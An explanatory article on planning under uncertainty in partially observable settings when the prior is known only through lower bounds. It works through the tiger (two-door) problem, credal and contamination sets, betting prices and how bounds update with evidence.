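# Planning When the Prior Is Known Only Through Lower Bounds

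## What is planning in belief space, and where does the prior enter?

Planning under uncertainty, a topic in artificial intelligence and operations research, means choosing actions over time when their outcomes, or even the present state of the world, are uncertain. Planning in belief space is the standard approach when the planner (a person, a robot or a program) cannot observe the state directly. The planner holds a probability distribution over the possible states and revises it as observations arrive. It chooses each action partly for its effect on the world and partly for what it will reveal. The prior is the distribution the planner starts from, before any observation.

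Most of the theory assumes that the prior is one exact set of probabilities. In practice, people can often defend only a weaker claim, such as that some possibility has a probability of at least 0.3. Researchers in statistics, economics, philosophy and computer science study how to reason and plan with such lower bounds. The effect of using bounds is easiest to see by comparison with the ordinary case, where the prior is exact.

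### States, observations and beliefs

Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, in *Integrated task and motion planning in belief space*, describe a household robot that does not know what every container in the house holds, or where someone left the car keys. It has to take some actions just to gain information, such as looking in a cupboard or asking someone a question. The *state* is the way the house actually is, including where the keys are. An *observation* is whatever the robot's sensors return, which may be wrong. A *belief* is a probability distribution over the possible states, and *belief space* is the set of all such distributions. With two possible states, a belief is a single number between 0 and 1, so belief space is a line segment. With three states, it is a triangle.

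Bayes' rule moves the planner from one belief to the next. If the planner holds belief b and makes observation o, its new belief in state s is

b′(s) = P(o | s) · b(s) / P(o),

where P(o | s) is the probability of making that observation if s is the true state, and P(o) is the sum of P(o | s) · b(s) over all the states. States that made the observation likely gain probability and the others lose it. If the action also changed the world, the planner first works out where each state would have gone and then applies the rule.

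Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, give an example in which an agent is in one of four squares in a row. The third square is the goal, and the other three look identical to each other but different from it. The agent knows it is not on the goal and gives each of the other squares a probability of one third. It tries to move east, which works nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west. If a wall blocks the move, it stays where it is. The move alone would put a third of the probability on the goal square. But the agent does not see the goal, so the probability of that square becomes zero, and rescaling the others to sum to one gives 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45 for the first, second and fourth squares. After the agent tries to move east again and still does not see the goal, the probabilities are 0.10, 0.164 and 0.736. It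 is now fairly confident that it is in the fourth square, although both observations were the same.

The standard model of such problems is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, the observation function gives the probability of each observation, and the reward function gives the payoff. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A *plan*, or *policy*, specifies an action for every sequence of observations that may arise. Its *value* is the expected total reward from following it. Many POMDPs also discount rewards, so later ones count for less.

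### Why the belief can replace the history

A planner can choose actions as well from its current belief as from a full record of its past actions and observations. The update above uses only the old belief, the latest action and the latest observation, so the current belief already contains everything the history reveals about the present state. Since what happens next depends only on the present state and future actions, two histories that end in the same belief have the same prospects and the same best way to continue. Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic for the agent's past history and initial belief, a result they trace to Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*.

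The most probable state is not an adequate summary of a belief because it omits how confident the planner is. If one planner thinks a danger lies on the left with probability 0.6 and another thinks so with probability 0.99, they agree on the most probable state, but the first should probably look again before moving.

The prior enters as the initial belief. The planner gets each later belief by updating the previous one, but the first can't come from observations, because the planner needs a belief before it can interpret them. The formal definition in *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2025) includes the initial distribution in the problem specification, alongside the transition and reward functions, so whoever specifies the problem has to supply it.

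### The two-door problem

The *two-door problem* adapts an example that Kaelbling and colleagues call the tiger problem. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other door gives 10. The planner may also leave, for a reward of 0, or listen, for a reward of −1. Each time it listens, it hears a sound from the left or the right, and the sound comes from the tiger's side with probability 0.85. The planner may listen as often as it likes. Opening a door or leaving ends the problem. Rewards are not discounted.

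The belief is one number, the probability b that the tiger is on the left. A left sound has probability 0.85 if the tiger is on the left and 0.15 if it is on the right. The ratio of the two, 17/3, is the *likelihood ratio* of the observation. Bayes' rule is simplest here in terms of the odds, b/(1 − b). Each left sound multiplies the odds by 17/3, and each right sound divides them by 17/3. From even odds, one left sound raises b to 0.85, a second to 0.970 and a third to 0.995.

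A left sound and a right sound cancel exactly, in any order, so the belief depends only on the prior and the *lead*, the number of left sounds minus the number of right sounds. Ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 different sequences but only eleven different leads, and a planner that knows the prior and stores only the lead can still compute the exact belief.

The best plan must therefore be a rule about leads. *Plan m/n* is to listen until left sounds lead by m or right sounds lead by n, then open the right door in the first case and the left door in the second. Under plan 2/3, for example, a left lead of two is enough to open the right door, but opening the left door takes a right lead of three. This suits a planner who suspected the left from the start.

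### What a plan is worth

While the planner listens, the lead goes up or down by one at each step until it hits m or −n. This is the gambler's ruin problem, in which a gambler wins or loses one dollar at a time and stops on reaching a target or going broke. The planner uses it to find the chance of finishing at the correct end and the expected number of steps.

Suppose the tiger is on the left. The lead then rises with probability p = 0.85 and falls with probability q = 0.15. Let h(i) be the chance of reaching m before −n when the lead stands i steps above −n. Ma (2026), in *First Step Analysis*, gets h by looking one step ahead:

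h(i) = p · h(i + 1) + q · h(i − 1).

Rearranged, this means that each increase h(i + 1) − h(i) is q/p times the increase before it. The increases form a geometric series, and they must add up to 1 between the bottom barrier, where h is 0, and the top one, where it is 1. Listening starts at a lead of zero, n steps above the bottom. Writing r for q/p = 3/17, the chance of ending at the correct barrier is

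h = (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − rᵐ⁺ⁿ),

which is also the form in which Columbia University's *Gambler's Ruin Problem* has it for a walk that starts at zero. If the tiger is on the right, m and n change places.

The expected number of listens follows from the average drift. Each sound moves the lead toward the correct barrier by p − q = 0.7 on average, so the expected final lead must equal 0.7 times the expected number of listens, T. Hence, with the tiger on the left,

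T = (m · h − n · (1 − h)) / 0.7,

and Ma's longer derivation, by solving a difference equation, comes to the same formula. The value of the plan is then 10h − 100(1 − h) − T.

For plan 3/3, r³ is about 0.0055 and h is 0.9945. The planner listens 4.24 times on average. The value is 9.95 − 0.55 − 4.24 = 5.16, and it is the same wherever the tiger is because the plan treats the two sides alike. Plan 2/3 is worth more when the tiger is on the left. In that case, the planner opens the safe door with probability 0.9947 after 2.82 listens on average, so the plan is worth 6.60. If the tiger is on the right, the chance of opening the tiger's door rises from about half a percent to 3.1 percent and the planner listens 4.06 times on average, so the plan is worth 2.53. The gap is wider for plan 2/4, which is worth 7.05 if the tiger is on the left and 1.13 if it is on the right.

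| Plan | Worth if tiger is on the left | Worth if tiger is on the right | Best when the prior on "left" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right door at once | 10 | −100 | above 0.983 |
| 1/5 | 8.56 | −15.04 | 0.946 to 0.983 |
| 1/4 | 8.49 | −13.85 | 0.912 to 0.946 |
| 2/4 | 7.05 | 1.13 | 0.756 to 0.912 |
| 2/3 | 6.60 | 2.53 | 0.647 to 0.756 |
| 3/3 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 0.353 to 0.647 |
| 3/2 | 2.53 | 6.60 | 0.244 to 0.353 |
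| 4/2 | 1.13 | 7.05 | 0.088 to 0.244 |
| 4/4 | 4.19 | 4.19 | never |
| 2/2 | 3.99 | 3.99 | never |
| Leave | 0 | 0 | never |

For priors below 0.088, the best plans mirror those in the first three rows. Leaving is never best, because plan 3/3 is worth 5.16 under any belief.

The original tiger problem, from Kaelbling and colleagues, has a different best plan. Opening a door restarts the problem with the tiger placed at random, so time spent listening delays the next chance at a reward. From even odds, the best plan is to stop listening at a lead of two. Counting the step of opening the door, plan 2/2 earns about 1.08 per step and plan 3/3 only 0.98, although plan 3/3 earns more per tiger. When Kaelbling and colleagues lowered the accuracy of listening to 0.65, the lead the agent needed grew from two to five.

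### When listening pays

Listening changes only the planner's belief about where the tiger is, yet the planner should still do it. At even odds, opening a door at random is worth (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Listening once and trusting the sound is worth −7.5, which is far better but still worse than walking away. Plan 2/2 is worth 3.99, and plan 3/3 is worth 5.16.

The gains stop after 3/3. Going from 2/2 to 3/3 takes about 1.55 more listens on average and lowers the chance of a mistake from 3.02 to 0.55 percent. A mistake turns +10 into −100, a loss of 110, so that reduction is worth 2.72. Going on to 4/4 takes another 1.46 listens for a reduction worth only 0.49.

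The planner needs no separate mechanism for curiosity to produce this behaviour. Kaelbling and colleagues stress that a POMDP makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information, because in general every action does some of both. A robot that stops to ask the way gains information but arrives later, and one that drives into a wall learns that the corridor is a dead end. The planner compares whole plans by their expected reward, so it chooses to listen only when the best plan includes listening.

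### Why the value of a plan is a straight line

The table gives only two numbers per plan, and two are enough to value the plan under every possible prior. A plan is a complete set of instructions. Once it is fixed, what happens if the tiger is on the left has nothing to do with how probable the planner thought "left" was. The prior only sets the weights:

value of a plan at prior b = b · (its worth if left) + (1 − b) · (its worth if right).

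Each plan's value is a straight line in b. Plan 3/3 is flat at 5.16, plan 2/3 rises from 2.53 at b = 0 to 6.60 at b = 1, and plan 2/4 rises from 1.13 to 7.05. At a prior of 0.7 the three are worth 5.16, 5.38 and 5.27, so plan 2/3 is best. The lines for 3/3 and 2/3 cross where 2.53 + 4.07b = 5.16, which is at b = 0.647. By symmetry, plan 3/3 is best only when b is between 0.353 and 0.647.

With more than two states, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, but the arithmetic is the same weighted sum. Bovy and colleagues call the list of a plan's values, one per state, by its usual name, an *α-vector*.

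The best value the planner can achieve at a given prior is the height of the highest line there. Across all priors, the highest lines form the *upper envelope*, a bowl-shaped curve made of straight segments. In the two-door problem, the envelope has eleven segments. It is flat at the bottom between 0.353 and 0.647 and rises to 10 at both ends. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, proved that the best value has this piecewise-linear, convex shape in every POMDP with finitely many steps left. Without a limit on the number of steps, the envelope stays convex but may need infinitely many segments.

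The convex shape of the value function also explains why free information cannot hurt. An observation replaces the current belief with one of several possible new ones, and the probability-weighted average of these is the old belief. On a convex curve, the average height at several points is never less than the height at their average. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) uses this argument to show that information is never worth less than zero before its cost is subtracted.

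The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) restates it with its conditions. The planner's acts must not alter the probabilities of the states, the planner must later follow through on the plan it now judges best, and the prior must be a genuine probability distribution. When acts influence the states, as they can in games against other players, extra information can lower expected reward. This result is for a planner with one prior. With several priors, the follow-through condition becomes hard to meet.

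### When nobody can say which prior is right

To read the best plan off the envelope, the planner needs the value of b, which the two-door problem does not provide. Suppose two advisers who know the building disagree about the probability that the tiger is on the left. The first puts it at 0.8 and recommends plan 2/4, while the second puts it at 0.3 and recommends plan 3/2. If the planner follows the first adviser but the second had the better prior, the chosen plan is worth 2.91 instead of the 5.38 available from the other. The opposite mistake loses about as much, giving 3.34 instead of 5.86.

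With enough sounds, the two advisers would come to agree on where this tiger is. But each listen reduces the reward by 1, and the planner has to stop long before the starting belief ceases to matter, so listening does not settle their dispute. After two more left sounds than right, the first adviser's belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.992 and the second's is 0.932. The first would now open the right door, while the second would keep listening.

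Real planners often don't know the prior exactly, or the other probabilities in their models. Suilen (2026), in *Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, calls it unrealistic to assume that the probabilities in these models are precisely known. People usually estimate them from past data, and small changes in them can greatly change the best plan and its value. Bovy and colleagues give the example of experts on an endangered bird species who disagree about parts of the model, where there is no good reason to prefer one expert to another.

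Averaging the advisers' numbers would give the planner another exact prior that somebody would have to justify. The planner could instead keep only what both advisers accept, that the probability of "left" is at least 0.3 and that of "right" at least 0.2. These bounds allow every prior on "left" from 0.3 to 0.8. Over that range the best plan changes from 3/2 to 3/3 to 2/3 to 2/4, so the bounds alone don't determine which plan to carry out.

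## What does it mean to know only that a probability is at least some number?

The advisers in the two-door problem disagree about the chance that the tiger is on the left, but both accept that it is at least 0.3. A statement of this form is a *lower bound*. Suppose the planner has a lower bound ℓ(s) for every state s, where ℓ(s) may be zero. The *prior set* contains every prior p that respects all the bounds:

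p(s) ≥ ℓ(s) for every state s, and Σp(s) = 1.

Philosophers and statisticians call the set of priors that satisfy the known lower bounds a *credal set*. The *lower probability* of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the *upper probability* is the largest.

The advisers' figures of 0.8 and 0.3 led to bounds of 0.3 on "left" and 0.2 on "right". To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the first adviser thinks again and comes down to 0.7. The bounds are then 0.3 on each door, and the two-door problem keeps them from here on. On the line segment of possible beliefs, the prior set is the part between 0.3 and 0.7:

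```
0             0.3                 0.7             1
|--------------[===================]--------------|
             probability of "left"
```

The set carries no weights. A prior of 0.31 belongs to it on the same terms as a prior of 0.5.

### What a bound on one state implies about the others

The upper end of the range, 0.7, follows from the lower bound on "right". Probabilities sum to 1, so if "right" has probability at least 0.3, "left" has at most 0.7. In general, a lower bound of x on any event is an upper bound of 1 − x on its complement. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, uses a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7, which is the same as lower bounds of 0.28 on heads and 0.3 on tails.

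Bounds can also contradict each other. If one adviser insisted on at least 0.6 for "left" and the other on at least 0.5 for "right", the bounds would sum to 1.1 and the prior set would be empty. If the bounds sum to exactly 1, the set contains a single prior. If they sum to less than 1, the leftover probability is called the *slack*, κ = 1 − Σℓ(s), which is 0.4 in the two-door problem.

A state reaches its highest possible probability, ℓ(s) + κ, when it takes all the slack. The same goes for groups of states, so the range for every event has the same width, κ, unless the event is certain or impossible. A planner that uses only lower bounds on single states therefore can't express that it knows the chance of one state to within 0.05 and the chance of another only to within 0.4. *Special Cases* (Destercke and Dubois, 2014), a survey of simple ways to represent uncertain probabilities, describes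 a format that adds a separate upper bound for each state. In that format, at least one prior satisfies the bounds as long as the lower bounds sum to at most 1 and the upper bounds to at least 1.

An opinion poll can illustrate slack. Suppose 30 percent of voters in a two-candidate election have settled on one candidate, 30 percent on the other, and 40 percent are undecided. Each candidate will get between 30 and 70 percent of the vote, and the undecided voters are the slack. Destercke and Dubois describe a similar poll with five candidates, two of them on the left, in which a voter may have decided only to vote for the left wing. That voter raises the lower bound for the left wing as a whole but not for either of its candidates. Bounds on groups of states can therefore contain information that is missing from bounds on single states.

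### Three doors

With three doors, each corner of the triangular belief space is certainty about one door, and a lower bound on a door cuts off the part of the triangle far from that door's corner. Destercke and Dubois take an example from the statistician Peter Walley that leads to bounds of 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16, with a slack of 0.2. If the doors are left (L), middle (M) and right (R), the prior set is the small triangle marked here:

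```
                    L
                  /   \
                /       \
              /           \
            /     #         \
          /     #####         \
        /     #########         \
      /                           \
    /                               \
  /                                   \
M---------------------------------------R
```

The corners of the small triangle are the three priors that give all the slack to one door: (0.60, 0.24, 0.16), (0.40, 0.44, 0.16) and (0.40, 0.24, 0.36). The small triangle has the same shape as the large one, with sides κ times as long. It fills belief space when the slack is 1 and shrinks to a point when the slack is 0.

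### The same set as a contaminated prior

Statisticians often reach the same set from a different starting point. They begin with one exact prior, the reference prior p₀, and allow for the possibility that it is partly wrong. The *contamination set* consists of all the mixtures

p = (1 − ε) · p₀ + ε · q,

where q can be any distribution at all. The reference prior has weight 1 − ε and the arbitrary distribution has weight ε.

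The priors that respect a set of lower bounds ℓ(s) with slack κ between 0 and 1 form a contamination set, with ε = κ and p₀(s) = ℓ(s)/(1 − κ), the bounds scaled up to sum to 1. Every mixture (1 − ε) · p₀(s) + ε · q(s) respects the bounds, because the first term equals ℓ(s) and the second is never negative. Conversely, if a prior p respects the bounds, the remainders p(s) − ℓ(s) are never negative and sum to κ. Dividing them by κ gives the distribution q that produces p.

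In the two-door problem, p₀ is the even prior and ε is 0.4, so p₀ contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to the probability of each door. For a prior of 0.65 on "left" and 0.35 on "right", q must contribute the remaining 0.35 and 0.05. Dividing these by 0.4 gives q = (0.875, 0.125).

Martin (2022), in *Details from the Week 03a example*, a note for a statistics course, proves the same result for infinitely many states. He also shows that no prior in the bounded set gives more than ε to an event whose reference probability is zero. Such a prior would be a counterexample, because no q could supply that much, but it would leave less than 1 − ε for everything else, where the lower bound is 1 − ε.

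Destercke and Dubois read 1 − ε as the probability that the source of p₀ is reliable. Their example is a watch that fails with known probability ε. If it works, it shows the right time. If it fails, the owner knows nothing about the time, and the arbitrary q represents this ignorance. This reading suits a planner who has one prior and only partly trusts it, but it suits the two advisers less well. Their original bounds of 0.3 and 0.2 give a reference prior of 0.6 on "left" with ε = 0.5, yet neither adviser proposed 0.6, which comes only from scaling the bounds.

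Lower bounds on groups of states need not give a contamination set. *Integral Imprecise Probability Metrics* (2025) restates a theorem that, for a finite number of states, every lower probability has a unique best approximation by a contamination set that contains every prior the lower probability allows. The approximation keeps only the lower probability of each single state, which can discard a lot of information. Suppose the planner knows only that the tiger is behind the left or the middle door with probability at least 0.8. Any one of the three doors could have probability zero, so all three single-state bounds are zero, and the approximation loses the 0.8 bound entirely.

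### The lowest expected value over the set

The planner can't compute the expected value of a plan without an exact prior, but it can compute the lowest value the plan might have. Split a prior from the set into the bounds ℓ(s) and the extra r(s) = p(s) − ℓ(s). The extra sums to κ. If the plan is worth V(s) in state s, its expected value is

Σℓ(s)V(s) + Σr(s)V(s).

Only the second sum changes from one prior to another. It is at its lowest when all the extra sits on the state where the plan does worst, so

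lowest expected value = Σℓ(s)V(s) + κ · min V(s).

Plan 2/3 is worth 6.60 if the tiger is on the left and 2.53 if it is on the right, so its lowest expected value is 0.3 × 6.60 + 0.3 × 2.53 + 0.4 × 2.53 = 3.75. The highest expected value uses 6.60 instead of 2.53 in the last term.

| Plan | Lowest | At the even prior | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 5.16 | 5.16 | 5.16 |
| 2/3 | 3.75 | 4.56 | 5.38 |
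| 2/4 | 2.91 | 4.09 | 5.27 |
| 1/4 | −7.15 | −2.68 | 1.79 |
| Open the right door at once | −67 | −45 | −23 |

The prior that gives the worst result depends on the plan. Plan 2/3 does worst at a prior of 0.3 on "left", and its mirror image, plan 3/2, does worst at 0.7. Under the worst-case rule, one of several a planner could adopt, the planner chooses the plan with the highest entry in the "lowest" column.

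The lowest value always occurs at a corner of the prior set. This is also true of other prior sets with flat sides, and *Robustness Analysis of Bayesian Networks with Local Convex Sets of Distributions* (Cozman, 2013) builds algorithms on it. With lower bounds on single states, there are only as many corners as states, and the formula gives the lowest value without listing them.

The term κ · min V(s) makes the result very sensitive to which states the planner includes. Suppose the planner adds a third state, with a tiger behind each door, and gives it a lower bound of zero, while the bounds on "left" and "right" stay at 0.3. If sounds in this state come from either side with equal chance, plan 3/3 takes nine listens on average and always ends at a tiger, so its value there is −109. The plan's lowest expected value falls from 5.16 to 0.6 × 5.16 − 0.4 × 109, or about −40.5. However unlikely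 the third state seems, the bounds allow it a probability of up to 0.4. A planner that adds a far-fetched state should therefore also raise the bounds on the others if it can.

The problem can get worse with infinitely many states. Chen, Berrett and colleagues (2026), in *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets*, derive the same formula with losses in place of values, so the last term is ε times the largest possible loss. If losses have no limit, this term is infinite for any ε above zero, and every decision looks equally bad. They therefore use data to learn a region that very probably contains most of the outcomes, let the contamination act only inside it, and separately bound the effect of outcomes outside it.

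### Bounds as betting prices

So far a lower bound has been a restriction on priors, but Walley also defined it in terms of what a person would do. Coolen explains this definition in *A Note on Bayesian Decision Theory with Imprecise Prior Probabilities* with a ticket that pays 1 if an event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Your lower probability for the event is the highest price at which you want to buy the ticket, and your upper probability is the lowest price at which you want to sell it. (More exactly, they are the limits of the acceptable prices.) The payoffs must be in units of utility, because you may value a second hundred dollars less than the first.

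In the two-door problem, the planner would buy a ticket on "left" for up to 0.30, sell one for 0.70 or more, and do neither at prices in between. The earlier theory of the mathematician Bruno de Finetti instead required a single price at which a person would both buy and sell.

The rule about complements also applies to bets. Selling a ticket on "left" for 0.70 has the same results as buying a ticket on "right" for 0.30. Either way, the bettor gains 0.70 if the tiger is on the right and loses 0.30 if it is on the left.

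A person with contradictory lower bounds, such as 0.6 on "left" and 0.5 on "right", would pay 1.10 for a pair of tickets that always returns 1. Troffaes calls this a sure loss and shows that a person's prices lead to one exactly when no prior satisfies all the bounds.

The formula for the lowest expected value also follows from the prices. Plan 2/3 yields at least 2.53 wherever the tiger is, and 4.07 more if it is on the left. The extra is worth 4.07 tickets on "left", for which the planner will pay 0.30 each. So the planner should be willing to pay 2.53 + 4.07 × 0.30 = 3.75 for the whole plan, the figure in the table.

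The gap between the two prices also shows how much the person knows. In Coolen's example, someone who has examined a coin and found it perfectly symmetrical gives heads a probability of one half, and so does someone who knows nothing about the coin. With two prices, the first person might quote 0.49 and 0.51, and the second 0.1 and 0.9. Walley proposed measuring the amount of information as 1/Δ − 1, where Δ is the gap. This is zero for someone who would only buy at 0 and sell at 1, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. In the two-door problem the gap is 0.4, so the measure is 1.5. Coolen has a theoretical argument for this formula but says it needs more research.

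### How the idea developed

One of the two lines of work that led to these sets grew out of doubts that every degree of belief is a number. The economist John Maynard Keynes argued in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that some pairs of probabilities cannot be compared, so that neither is larger and they are not equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* notes that Keynes thought of probability as a logical relation between propositions, so it is unclear whether he would have accepted sets of priors as a model of belief. In 1940 the mathematician Bernard Koopman started from comparisons of the form "this is at least as probable as that" and derived lower and upper numerical values by comparing propositions with scales of equally likely cases.

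The statistician I. J. Good thought that most subjective probabilities can be stated only as intervals. On the usual reading of his view, a person has an exact probability in a "black box" that they can't look into and that yields only rough comparisons. The philosopher Isaac Levi disagreed, arguing from the 1970s on that someone can examine the evidence with complete clarity and conclude that it does not justify any exact number. The range of probabilities is then the person's considered opinion and does not approximate a hidden number.

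Levi also argued for including the priors in the middle, because someone torn between 0.3 and 0.7 could settle the conflict at any weighted average of the two and shouldn't rule any of them out in advance. According to the encyclopedia's entry, he never clearly explained why weighted averages, and only those, should count. This matters for the two advisers because lower bounds that admit both of their priors also admit everything in between, including 0.5, which neither adviser believes.

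The betting approach arose alongside this work. In 1961 the statistician C. A. B. Smith studied the consistency of people who quote different odds for and against the same event. The philosopher Peter Williams developed the theory in the 1970s, and Walley's *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) brought it together and made "imprecise probability" the usual name for the field.

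The other line of work began in 1964, when the statistician Peter Huber studied samples in which most observations come from a known kind of distribution but a fraction ε could come from anywhere, for instance through faulty measurements. The word "contamination" comes from this setting. According to *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014), James Berger explicitly assumed in 1984 that nobody can elicit a prior without error, especially in limited time, and in 1986 Berger and Mark Berliner used the contamination set as a class of priors. Statisticians in this tradition usually restrict q, for example to distributions with a single peak, to keep the class from getting too big. This makes the class smaller than the set that the lower bounds alone would give.

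### Other ways to be unsure about a prior

Using only the even prior gives the planner a definite answer, plan 3/3, and definite prices, but commits it to much more than the advisers agreed on. It would pay up to 0.50 for a ticket on either door, while the planner with bounds would pay at most 0.30. An even prior also depends on how the planner lists the states. If it splits "left" into "left and asleep" and "left and awake" and spreads the probability evenly over the three states, the probability of "left" rises from one half to two thirds. The split doesn't affect the judgement that "left" has probability at least 0.3.

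The planner might instead use a prior over priors, treating every value of b between 0.3 and 0.7 as equally probable. In the two-door problem, it would behave exactly as if it had the even prior. Each plan's value is linear in b, so its average over these values of b is its value at their average, 0.5. Listening doesn't change this, because the sounds depend on where this tiger is and not on how someone chose its door. The spread would matter if new tigers kept arriving with the same unknown b, since each one would be evidence about b. Someone would still have to justify the distribution over priors, and Coolen, following Walley, says that this only postpones the problem.

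In 1982, Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin proposed a planner that keeps a set of priors, attaches a reliability to each, and ignores those below some threshold. Their example uses three tennis matches. In match A, you know the players are equally good. In match B, you have never heard of either player, and in match C, you know that one is far better but not which. In all three, someone might give the player who serves first an even chance of winning. The reliable priors cluster around one half in match A, spread widely in match B, and lie near the two ends in match C. Lower bounds distinguish A from the others, but they give the same wide range for B and C.

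A set of priors can contain more information than its lower and upper probabilities, as *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* stresses. Suppose a bag holds blue, yellow and red marbles, and you know only that blue and yellow are equally likely. Then blue and yellow each have a probability between 0 and 0.5. A distribution with 0.4 on blue, 0.1 on yellow and 0.5 on red satisfies every lower and upper probability of this set, even though it makes blue more likely than yellow.

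*Density-ratio classes* limit the ratios between probabilities. In the version Destercke and Dubois call the odds-ratio model, the ratio between the probabilities of any two events can fall at most a fixed fraction below its value under the reference prior. With two states, this is equivalent to an interval, so a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 is the same as odds between 3/7 and 7/3. With more states, the odds-ratio model and the contamination set differ most over unlikely states. If the reference prior gives a state probability 0.001 and ε is 0.2, the contamination set allows a probability of up to about 0.2, while the odds-ratio model allows only about 0.00125.

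This would solve the problem of the tiger behind each door, but the planner would need a reference prior whose ratios it trusts even for far-fetched states, which are the ratios people find hardest to judge. Another advantage of the odds-ratio model is that it keeps its form when the planner applies Bayes' rule, while a contamination set with three or more states generally does not.

*Probability boxes* give a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a quantity is at most x, for every x. They suit quantities with a natural order, such as the lifetime of a machine part. Destercke and Dubois note that engineers use them in safety studies, where the usual question is whether something exceeds a threshold. Probability boxes don't suit the doors, because the doors have no order that matters to the planner.

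### Where the bounds come from

People use bounds when an exact number would be arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* asks how confident you should be that the world will warm by more than four degrees by 2080. If you answer 0.75, it is hard to explain why you didn't answer 0.7497. A lower bound of 0.7 is easier to defend because it holds for both numbers.

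Cozman lists some common reasons for having a set of priors, such as a person lacking the time, patience or confidence to give exact values, or several experts disagreeing. The planner can then ask for the bounds directly, by asking an expert whether they would buy the ticket at 0.2, at 0.3 and at 0.35. The price at which the expert stops buying is the lower bound for that state. The planner repeats the questions for the other states to get their bounds.

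Coolen works through an example with three invented experts, who each give a lower and an upper probability that a machine part will fail within a certain time. Coolen asks them about the lifetime, which they can observe, and derives bounds on the parameter of the statistical model from their answers.

| Part fails within | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.04–0.15 | 0.05–0.17 | 0.11–0.47 |
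| 12 months | 0.22–0.42 | 0.20–0.42 | 0.32–0.76 |
| 18 months | 0.46–0.68 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.55–0.89 |
| 24 months | 0.66–0.83 | 0.60–0.78 | 0.80–0.96 |

Walley gives two simple ways to combine the experts' bounds. The cautious way takes the smallest lower probability and the largest upper one, which gives 0.60 to 0.96 for failure within 24 months. Every expert accepts the resulting prices, and the bounds in the two-door problem were found this way. The bold way takes the largest lower probability and the smallest upper one. This gives a narrow 0.32 to 0.42 at 12 months, but at 24 months the lower probability is 0.80 and the upper one 0.78, which is a contradiction. Coolen considers the contradiction useful because it shows where the experts truly disagree: expert B would gladly sell a ticket at 0.79, and expert C would gladly buy it. Two experts with exact probabilities would disagree about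 nearly everything, so the planner would learn much less from a disagreement between them.

Bounds can also come from data. The imprecise Dirichlet model turns counts of past cases into bounds that tighten as the counts grow. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) builds bounds from several data sets that may come from different sources. It fits a distribution to each data set, discounts each distribution by a separate ε, and uses the lowest discounted probability of each event as its lower bound. In its example, four data sets give the first of three outcomes probabilities of 0.3, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.15. After discounting, that outcome's lower probability is 0.09 and its upper probability is 0.58.

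Choosing the size of ε is harder, and data alone may not be enough to do it. Chen and colleagues consider a model trained in one environment and used in another, where a fraction of the cases come from an unknown source. They point out that this fraction can't be determined from the training data, which contain no cases from that source. So they treat ε as a setting for how much protection to build in, and choose it by testing.

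In one experiment, the method predicted house prices in the west of California from data on the east. ε was chosen by repeatedly holding out blocks of the eastern region, and the average error was 13 percent lower than with the best competing method. In a simulated stock-ordering problem, the method did best when the test data were contaminated. When they weren't, large values of ε made the orders too cautious.

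These tests need records from several places or groups, and a planner with one tiger and two doors has none, so it has to rely on the advisers' judgement. If it suspects they were overconfident, it can also discount their bounds, using the method Destercke and Dubois describe for mixing a lower probability with complete ignorance. *Distorting lower probabilities using common distortion models* (Nieto-Barba, Montes and Miranda, 2025) studies this and related ways of widening bounds that someone considers too precise. Giving the advisers' bounds a weight of 0.9 lowers each from 0.3 to 0.27 and raises the slack to 0.46. The lowest expected value of plan 2/3 falls from 3.75 to 3.63, while that of plan 3/3 stays at 5.16.

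## What happens to the bounds when evidence arrives?

A planner with a set of priors applies Bayes' rule to each one and keeps all the resulting *posteriors*, the beliefs that follow from each prior after the observation. In the two-door problem, where the prior on "left" lies between 0.3 and 0.7, one left sound turns 0.3 into 0.708, 0.5 into 0.85 and 0.7 into 0.930, so the new range is 0.708 to 0.930.

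### A formula for the new bounds

The planner can compute the new bounds without checking each prior separately. Take an event A, such as "the tiger is on the left", and an observation o. Let X be the sum of p(s) · P(o | s) over the states in A, and let Y be the same sum over the states outside A. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of A is X/(X + Y), which falls when X falls or Y rises.

As before, every prior in the set consists of the bounds ℓ(s) plus some way of handing out the slack κ. Slack given to a state in A can only raise X, so the lowest posterior has none there. Slack given to a state outside A raises Y, and raises it most at the state that makes o most probable. The lower posterior probability of A is therefore

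After observation o, the lower bound on the probability that the state is in A, a proper subset of the states, becomes [Σ ℓ(s)P(o | s) over A] / [Σ ℓ(s)P(o | s) over all states + κ · max P(o | s) outside A], provided the denominator is positive. Here ℓ(s) is the prior lower bound on state s, P(o | s) is the probability of observing o in that state, and κ = 1 − Σ ℓ(s) is the prior probability that the lower bounds leave unassigned. The maximum appears because the posterior probability of A is lowest when all of κ is on the state outside A that makes o most likely.

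For the upper probability, the slack goes to the state in A that makes o most probable. This adds κ · max_{s ∈ A} P(o | s) to both the numerator and the denominator.

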